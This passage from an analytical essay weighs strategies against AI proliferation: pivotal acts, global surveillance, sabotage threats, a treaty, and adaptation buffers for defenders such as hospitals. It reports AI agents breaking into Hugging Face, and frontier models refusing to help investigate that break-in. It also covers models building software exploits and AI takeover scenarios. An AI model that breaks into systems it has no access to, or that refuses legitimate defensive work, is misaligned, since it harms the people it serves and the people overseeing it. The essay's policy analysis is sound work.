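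Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. People often cooperate when they play repeatedly, because they can punish a traitor in the next round, but here the losers don't get another round.

The number of owners matters a lot. If each of n owners has a probability p of attacking in any year, the chance that peace lasts T years is

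(1 − p)^(nT)

Suppose p is 1%. With a hundred owners, peace has a 37% chance of lasting one year. With five, it has a 61% chance of lasting ten years but an 8% chance of lasting fifty. The 1% is invented, and real owners would react to each other, but the calculation shows why Herd worries about proliferation even among people who are mostly decent.

He changed his conclusions after readers responded. He now thinks the danger would be so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before self-improving AGI spread. He also thinks a handful of governments could each have a superintelligence and survive for a while, though not indefinitely. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AGIs using as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other countries accepted it. They would then work out how to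 give an AI good values of its own and hand over to it before somebody vicious took control.

One commenter found a contradiction in the original argument. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act is feasible, because the first attack could be a pivotal act. If a pivotal act isn't feasible, a vicious attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing either. Herd accepted that a pivotal act and a vicious attack need the same abilities, but said that a decent person will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst person is likely to move first. This is a good answer, but it also counts against his revised view, which relies on fairly decent people acting early.

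His scenario also assumes that an AGI can prepare for war without anyone noticing. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who argues that a pivotal act is necessary if the decisive weapons favour either the attacker or the cleverer side, and if someone can also build them cheaply or secretly. If the weapons needed enormous factories, other AGI owners could notice the preparations. Herd thinks that an AGI could build underground, or far from Earth if it had to. But a factory in space would be expensive, and other AGI owners could detect the rocket launches needed to build it.

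### Critch's objections

Critch agrees that AGI could kill everyone and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if allowed to. He denies that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he argues that such a plan does harm years before anyone can carry it out.

The company would have to hire people willing to attack other organisations, and those organisations would stop trusting it. Its staff would also find it harder to trust each other as the company grew, because a new employee with ordinary doubts might look like someone who would betray the plan. If the company did build AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could shut them down. Competitors would hear about the plan from former employees, which would give them a reason to race and perhaps to fear for their own safety.

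In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive should find such employees unnerving, because someone who would sabotage a rival for the greater good might one day leave with the company's AGI over a different idea of it.

Critch thinks the company has a better option. Long before AGI, it will probably build something that surprises people. It can show this to influential outsiders who doubted the danger, and they can help regulate the technology. He objects to AI companies planning to build and use ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but not to humanity having them.

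Wentworth replied that frightening demonstrations often don't work. The world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though it is easier to understand than AI and far less money depends on it. He also thought that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still analysing the act and ignoring the effects that intending it would have along the way. Wentworth replied that, even counting everyone's hostile reactions, aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by several orders of magnitude.

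Events since then give some support to both Critch and Wentworth. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the American government set up a task force and the leading companies signed voluntary principles. Outsiders did respond to a demonstration, as Critch expected, but they didn't stop anyone from building more capable AI. Governments now watch the companies much more closely, which must make it harder for a company to prepare a pivotal act in secret. Wentworth therefore seems too confident in his estimate, although he may still be right that joint action is unlikely.

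#### Many actors instead of one

Critch still wants the world to change direction, but he distinguishes a pivotal outcome from a pivotal act and proposes that many institutions produce the outcome in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable machines that seem to be running rogue AI. Some companies might design the devices, and governments might install them in their own territory. He says this would be hard to coordinate, but safer than having one company do everything, because the world wouldn't change all at once.

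Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He also asked how much violence Critch had in mind, who would control the system and whether they would stay friendly. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another commenter compared each device to a missile that launches itself after a false alarm, and asked what the system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

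Those are fair questions, and Critch's sketch doesn't answer them. Somebody would have to coerce the countries that refused. But coercion by many governments under agreed rules differs from coercion by a company's staff, even if both use the same force, because each government can refuse to take part and can check what the others are doing. Critch has shown that one company shouldn't hold this power, but not that the world could do without it.

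### Who should decide?

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has answered people who ask whether a small group should get so much control over the future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to handle the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job falls to whoever is there when it needs doing, and he doubts that a committee would do it well.

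But he agrees that a small group mustn't decide how the future goes. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger and leave the choice of what comes afterwards to some process that allows people's moral views to improve. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their values in place for ever, and he thinks the same of ours. Once nobody could destroy the world, there would be plenty of time to design the process.

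Soares argues that anyone who solved alignment well enough to survive would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would also tend to see why they shouldn't rule the world. The alignment researchers he knows take equality and moral humility for granted.

His distinction is useful, but the two parts are hard to keep apart in practice. The group would hold overwhelming power while it decided when the danger was over, which processes counted as healthy and what to do about people who resisted. Being good at alignment is also weak evidence that the group would give up power. The researchers might not be in charge, either, because a chief executive or a government could take over the project once it worked. If Herd is right that the least scrupulous owner will move first, the person who carries out a pivotal act is unlikely to be one of the researchers Soares trusts.

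### Watching everyone

Governments have more legitimacy than companies, and many people who want forcible prevention would prefer that governments do it. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes the plan that would reach furthest into ordinary life.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey balls have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to use one, there would be 800 such people in a world of eight billion.

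He calls the condition that leaves the world vulnerable to such a discovery "semi-anarchic". Governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that almost anything will appeal to somebody. Preventive policing would address the first weakness and global governance the second.

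Bostrom's extreme example of preventive policing is a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that are always on. Software looks for signs that the wearer is making a forbidden weapon, and an officer checks anything suspicious and can send help to intervene. Bostrom calls the device, with some irony, a freedom tag. He says it might be necessary after a sufficiently bad discovery, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it to make his rule permanent.

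Mistakes would be a problem even under a good government. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would face 80,000 innocent people daily. Making the software less sensitive would miss more of the guilty, and after a black ball a single miss might be fatal. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error. Herd considers a version in which a loose coalition of AGIs monitors people and encryption protects their privacy, but he doesn't know whether that is possible.

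Watching everyone would be an excessive way to prevent superintelligence as long as building it takes a giant data centre. Surveillance on Bostrom's scale makes more sense against a person with a laptop and a dangerous model that is already widely available, because inspecting data centres would not find him.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would leave the use of force to rival great powers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that helped to prevent nuclear war.

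Suppose the United States started a project to build superintelligence and dominate other countries. If it kept control of the result, China would be at its mercy. If it lost control, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. Either way, China would have a strong reason to disable the project before it finished, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should start such a project.

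Hendrycks and colleagues think the two countries are already in roughly this situation, because AI projects are hard to protect. Satellites can see a large data centre, and no current defence protects one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and a rival could still interfere during construction or recruit an insider.

The spies would mainly look for an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build better AIs. The response would start with espionage and covert sabotage. If that failed, a government could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want data centres built far from cities, and they want each government to make its escalation ladder clear so that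 the other doesn't misread an attack. They also suggest an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

Governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and inspectors could help them tell whether a data centre is being used in a bid for dominance or to answer customers' questions. An AI might one day do the inspecting and report only whether the site kept to the rules. Terrorists are less predictable than governments, so the paper's strategy relies on keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from them.

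#### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before the dangerous event, using uncertain evidence about how close the other side is to it. AI companies already use AI in their research, and its share of the work grows gradually, so a government that acts early may be attacking an ordinary business. If it waits until it is certain, it may be too late.

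Covert sabotage also makes a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues like it because it leaves few signs and causes less diplomatic trouble. But if a developer thinks its training run failed because of an ordinary bug, it will fix the bug and try again. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it deters only people who know or strongly suspect that it happens.

A government may pursue superintelligence even if it knows that a rival threatens to stop it. Suppose it thinks the rival has an 80% chance of detecting its project in time, and a 70% chance of stopping the project if it does. The project then has a 44% chance of surviving. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently secure might accept those odds, especially if it thought the rival was about to try the same thing.

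Companies have kept building bigger data centres since the paper appeared. Perhaps no rival government yet thinks they threaten its survival, or perhaps the threat of attack doesn't deter anyone. The theory is hard to test because people will learn where the red line is only when someone crosses it, and the first test could be an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last decades. They hope it will gain time and push governments towards inspections. This aim is more modest and more plausible than permanent prevention. The threat is strongest while dangerous projects need enormous buildings, and it will weaken if better algorithms let them use smaller ones.

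### A treaty with enforcement

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would ban, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, has tried to design an agreement that meets both objections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that could last for decades.

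The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council. They would persuade other countries to join with benefits such as access to permitted AI or, if necessary, sanctions. The draft's designers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Unlike the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer after America has won, this one would bind both rivals before either had superintelligence.

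#### What the treaty would limit

The treaty limits training runs by their total number of computing operations. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

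Governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore do modest experiments without inspectors, but would struggle to train anything like a 2025 frontier model in secret.

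Better algorithms would undermine the limits on computing power. The draft assumes that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years an unmonitored training run could achieve what takes a run at the upper limit today. At 20× a year, Scher's best guess for how fast latecomers catch up, it would take a year and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, though they say they dislike doing so. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

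The restriction on research may be the least reliable part of the plan. A large data centre is easier to detect, because of its electricity use and heat, than a researcher working out an idea at home. The treaty would stop researchers from publishing or openly testing such ideas, which should slow progress a lot, but it wouldn't stop a government from secretly employing fifty researchers. Inspectors would watch permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might reveal that someone had broken the rules.

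#### What happens to cheats

A country that refused to join, or broke the rules openly, would first face export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If it still seemed to be building superintelligence, other countries could disrupt the project. The treaty calls on its members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders. It also includes a process for settling disputes, so that governments don't attack each other over a misunderstanding.

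The MIRI draft says a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, hasn't met that standard, since India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and North Korea left. If the chance of a successful secret project were 1% a year, the chance of at least one over thirty years would be 26%.

That would still be much better than building superintelligence now, if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. Even if it has only a 10% chance of causing extinction, the risk over those thirty years would fall to about 2.6%. This estimate leaves out what happens after the treaty ends and the chance that enforcement starts a major war. The draft argues that no government should accept a 10% risk of extinction, and compares this with the far smaller risks that regulators tolerate from nuclear plants. That is a strong reason to accept high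 economic costs, but a weaker reason to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, which could itself lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

Enforcement works best against weak countries. If Chinese inspectors discovered an illegal American project, or the other way round, sanctions might not be enough, and the council couldn't overrule one of its two founding members. The injured country would have to threaten sabotage, as in MAIM. The treaty would still improve on MAIM, because both countries would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation and would have inspectors' evidence of it.

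The treaty also leaves the chips intact. A country that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run almost at once, while others were still debating a response. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories would make a breakout take a decade or more, but would also deprive the world of the safe uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors and determined governments to offset the added risk. Buterin's soft pause leaves chips in place too, but it only has to work for a year or two.

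#### Is there enough will, and enough time?

MIRI accepts that governments won't sign this now and suggests starting with transparency measures and building up from there. The talks that America and China agreed to in 2026 would fit an early stage, since they cover testing and warnings about incidents but don't limit what either country may build.

The delay matters because the limits apply only to training. If someone has already trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe or automate most AI research, governments also have to control who runs it, which requires much more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon after November 2025. Models have improved a lot since, so the same limits may already be too permissive.

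Scher and colleagues also address the fear that their treaty would help tyrants. They admit that tracking chips and researchers gives governments dangerous powers, but say that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is forty years away, the world would have accepted the surveillance and lost the benefits of better AI long before the danger arrived.

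### What each kind of force would leave in place

All of these plans assume that enough force could stop AI from spreading. They would stop different things, though, and only a very thorough pivotal act would reverse the spread that has already happened.

MIRI's treaty and the threat of sabotage are both aimed at the most advanced AI systems. If either worked, no competitor would build the next system and the halt would last, so the rivals claim and the halt claim would both be false. But neither would do much about a criminal who has already downloaded a model that can hack a power grid. The treaty lets people run existing models, and he needs only a few chips to do so. The treaty's research ban would slow the fall in costs that puts such abilities within reach of more people, but it couldn't take back a model that has already been published.

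The surveillance Bostrom describes could catch that criminal, because it monitors what people do with a capability once they have it. Burning all GPUs could also stop him, if his were destroyed too, but hospitals and everyone else who relies on the same chips would lose them as well.

The force needed also grows as training gets cheaper, and inspectors would have to enter private homes if ordinary computers became powerful enough for it. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so anyway. Their treaty therefore depends on stopping algorithmic progress before training becomes possible on those computers. If it failed, its supporters would have to choose between something like Bostrom's surveillance and living with the spread of whatever a home computer could build.

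## Whether defences can be ready in time

If nobody stops dangerous capabilities from spreading, people need defences before attackers get those capabilities. A repair to a power grid's software doesn't help much if it comes a year after the tools for attacking the grid. So it makes sense to ask when a defence would be ready before asking how many attacks it would stop.

### The adaptation buffer

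In April 2025 Helen Toner proposed an alternative to permanent controls on dangerous AI. It relies on the delay between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and the point when almost anyone can get it, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do, so Toner suggests using it to teach infrastructure companies about the attacks they are likely to face, plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and prepare factories to produce vaccines quickly. She adds that she isn't an expert on hacking or disease and that her suggestions are only a sketch.

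Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open versions of a new capability. Researchers can also make it start sooner by forecasting the capability, partly through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Toner considered this warning clear enough to say that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

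A forecast doesn't take away anyone's access, but hacking ability may be hard to forecast. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company may therefore not know how well its next model can hack until after training. It also can't easily delay the hacking ability without delaying the programming improvements its customers want.

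Toner doesn't claim the buffer will be long enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and an international crisis, she would be pessimistic about our chances. The buffer could also disappear suddenly if someone found a way to make models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking.

She doesn't offer the buffer as an answer to AI takeover either. People have a lot of experience with criminals getting better tools, but none with machines smarter than themselves. The buffer also covers only the time before a capability spreads, and the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears would be lethal while only one company had it. Buterin's soft pause is at least designed for that case.

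Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want something close to her own policy. When she presses them, they often say they are at least as worried about takeover as about terrorists, and that AI is moving so fast that controls would only need to last a year or two. They talk about terrorists because takeover sounds strange. Listeners then think they want permanent, very invasive controls, and object to those.

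### What defenders can do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps by which AI causes harm. Someone develops a capability, other people get access to it, and one of them uses it dangerously. That use causes initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Controls on AI models are meant to interrupt the first two steps. Adaptation is meant to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage, assuming the first two steps happen.

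Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into letting him into its computers. He plans to sell what he finds to a foreign government. The manufacturer can avoid some of these attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails, and by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. It can also limit the damage by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that the foreign government can't trust what it buys.

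These measures take different amounts of time. The manufacturer could take contact details off its website in an afternoon, but replacing its old software might take a year. Defenders with a short buffer can therefore do something useful before they finish the slow work. A hospital with good backups can also recover from some attacks that it wasn't ready to prevent.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They note that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harm was widely understood. A buffer of a few months would require much faster action.

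### Should governments rely on adaptation?

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Such technologies often begin with a period of chaos, after which attackers and defenders adjust to each other. In "The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate" (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI, but asks what would follow if it were wrong.

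Thompson worries that AI will learn to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If each AI model built a better one, terrifying capabilities might appear faster than laws and governments could cope with. The first country to reach that point might also gain a lasting advantage over the others.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They read him as supporting extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous. They think this defence would be brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that a bomb needs, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls everywhere at once. A country that had relied on them would then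 have few other protections.

Resilience means that the worst happens only if many people fail to prevent it. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want DNA orders screened, as Toner suggests, and dangerous materials tracked. Both measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

The argument about chokepoints is right for capabilities that are a few years old, but less so for the frontier, where a few governments control the supply of advanced chips. Having many defences also doesn't mean every target has them. A criminal can look for the one hospital that did nothing, although breaching it wouldn't expose all the others.

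Kapoor and Narayanan draw some encouragement from the history of computer security. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. Companies responded with safer browsers, better testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments didn't have to restrict access to computers. For years anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. These find flaws on a scale no human could match, but they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who finds a flaw with a fuzzer usually still needs the skill to turn it into an attack, while Mythos and GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and turn them into attacks.

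Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Building it in the United States would require money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, which don't work together well, whereas a president can restrict a few companies on his own authority. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. That would be good, but it would be slow. The worse a government is at organising defences, the more time it needs, and the more valuable it is to delay the spread of AI capability.

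They accept that some testing of models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. Thompson could answer that adaptation is no use against a capability that nobody saw coming. Unforeseen capabilities are a real problem for forecasting, but also for restrictions, since a government can't single out a model for an ability nobody knows it has. It would have to hold back every model much stronger than existing ones until somebody had tested it.

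### A hospital that needs a year

Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability, and a hospital network needs 12 months to fix its systems: two to find the flaws, two for its suppliers to write the fixes, and eight to install them without disrupting patient care. The network is exposed for eight months if an open model with the same ability appears four months after the closed one, the low end of AISI's estimate for hacking, and for five months if it appears after seven.

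In general, the number of months of exposure is

E = s + T − L

or zero if that is negative. Here s is when the hospital starts work, counted in months from the first appearance of the capability, T is how long the work takes, and L is when the open model arrives. The example assumes that the hospital starts immediately, so s is zero.

| What happens | Months exposed if the open model takes 4 months | Months exposed if it takes 7 months |
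|---|---|---|
| The hospital starts when the closed model appears | 8 | 5 |
| It starts only when the open model appears | 12 | 12 |
| Early access to the closed model makes finding flaws almost instant | 6 | 3 |
| A forecast lets it start 3 months early | 5 | 2 |
| The open developer delays release by 3 months | 5 | 2 |
| Installation takes 4 months instead of 8 | 4 | 1 |

A hospital that hears about the danger only when criminals can download the model gets no benefit from the lag. Early access therefore helps partly because defenders learn sooner that they have a problem. It also helps them find flaws faster, but that saves only two months in this example because finding flaws is a small part of the work.

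A three-month forecast and a three-month delay have the same effect on this hospital. A delay also protects people who did nothing about the forecast, provided they use the extra time. But it can take tools away from defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on American frontier models made them refuse to help.

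No single change in the table removes the exposure. If the hospital both started three months early and installed its fixes in four months, it would be exposed for one month in the worse case and not at all in the other.

Counting months treats the hospital as completely exposed until it has fixed every flaw, which is too pessimistic if it fixes them steadily. In that case, it would have fixed a third after four months and more than half after seven. If the expected damage is proportional to the number of unfixed flaws and how long they stay unfixed, an open model that arrives after seven months leads to about 60% less damage than one that arrives after four. The reduction could be smaller, because an attacker sometimes needs only one flaw.

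The example is too optimistic in other ways. Spies who steal a closed model, or criminals who get around its safeguards, don't have to wait for an open one. The hospital will also face more than one new capability. If each takes a year to deal with and another arrives every six months, the hospital will never catch up unless it can work on two at once.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, including companies that build or maintain important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Many of the new partners supply software to others, so a hospital could benefit without having access itself. Even so, Glasswing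 had reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need tools of this kind.

Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

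Anthropic itself also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model classified 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security companies, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or about one in seven.

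A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code moved much faster, using another Claude model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A hospital that depends on a supplier's software can't do that, and must wait for the supplier's fix before it can install anything. Anthropic says users often take a long time to install a fix, but doesn't say how long they took with the flaws Mythos found.

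Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks something is fishy about the data. He complains that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been fixed and that Anthropic asks people to trust it without giving details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe unfixed flaws, since criminals would read the descriptions too. But without those details, outsiders can't check its claims until much of the head start is over.

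There is independent evidence that Mythos is very good at hacking, but not that Glasswing has made anyone safer. In AISI's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about as good. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos therefore didn't limit the ability to one company for long, although OpenAI could still put safeguards on its own model.

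In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than three months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model shares Mythos's strong ability to build complete attacks without help. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on one test of attacks against Chrome's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts and Mythos 56 times.

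Outside evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, but not necessarily that it matches Mythos. The US government's CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months, which, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Glasswing's partners had a head start of nearly five months if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos, as Anthropic believes, and perhaps slightly longer if Epoch's estimate is right.

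That is very little time by software companies' usual standards. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a fix appears. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws by 22 May, and the 90 days for the last of them ended around 20 August. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 about a week later. In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, so the maintainers had even less time for those.

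#### A two-week delay

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to complete its safety checks, while selected partners used the model. One observer told Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

In the hospital example, two weeks would reduce the exposure from 8 months to 7.5. That reduction could still help if the partners used the time to fix the few flaws the model was best at exploiting. Z.ai said it would restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users but, according to Axios, also admitted it couldn't control how people changed the model once they had the weights.

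#### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI gives security specialists early access through a programme called Daybreak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a new hacking model to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the programme's most restricted tier, and planned to give it to the rest of that tier within weeks. All Daybreak Red customers got an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, straight away.

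OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The company also says the model helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI has reported 304 critical flaws to the kernel's maintainers, with a proposed fix for each. The proposed fixes could save some time, though the maintainers still have to check them.

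The Firefox result is only partly reassuring, because Mozilla had already used Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws in the spring, and a better model found 81 more serious ones in the autumn. Each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, and the buffer for those flaws starts again, so defenders can't treat the hospital's 12 months of work as a one-time job.

### When a fix helps the attacker

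Publishing a fix can also put users at risk. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a change to its code and work out what the flaw was before most users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it the "patch gap". The attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's fixes could read files on a user's computer as soon as the user opened a web page.

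*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian report on the experiments, adds that the attack worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, and that the model took 12 to 48 hours to prepare it for each version. The attack also relied on an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, and the model rediscovered that flaw every time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after the researchers had warned it. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed.

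Anthropic's researchers had some success attacking Chrome with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, but they started from two known flaws. According to Kumari, the model combined the flaws into an attack in eight hours, for about $20 and with 20 minutes of human attention.

For the hospital, "faster patching" should therefore mean less time between a fix's publication and its installation. If suppliers publish fixes sooner but the hospital still takes eight months to install them, criminals can learn from them how to attack sooner and the hospital stays exposed. A browser company can do much of this by sending updates automatically, and it can keep changes that fix security flaws out of public view until the update is ready. Updating a hospital scanner is harder, because somebody may have to take it out of use and check that it still works.

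In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his claim, made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open in April. He had based it on the little public evidence of harm more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. Then "Black October", a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures, overstretched the specialists who respond to cyberattacks. Lambert largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult work.

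Lambert points out that the Firefox attack still depends on a victim visiting the attacker's website, so a working attack is only one step towards doing damage. He also treats the strain on responders as a sign that people are fixing the problem. Two months is too short to tell whether he is right, especially since a hospital that started work when Mythos appeared in April would still have had about five months left.

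## Whether defence can stop enough attacks

Suppose the hospital network finishes its repairs before criminals can download the new hacking model, and its security staff have a model just as good. Attackers will keep trying, and some can try thousands of times. The hospitals still need to know how many attacks will get through and how much damage they will do.

The offence–defence balance doesn't show whether defence can stop enough attacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the phrase for several things, including the relative cost of attacking, its difficulty and the extent of the damage. Most comparisons are of cost, and these can strongly favour defence even when it isn't good enough. If a hospital spends $1 million on security and an attacker then needs $100 million to break in, the balance favours defence by a hundred to one. Criminals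 will go elsewhere, but a hostile government that badly wants the hospital's records can pay the $100 million.

Adequate defence is a stricter test. It means keeping total expected harm below some stated level that people are willing to tolerate. Roughly, the expected harm is

H = n × p × h

where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The balance mostly concerns p, but AI could also raise n and h.

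### A thousand attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

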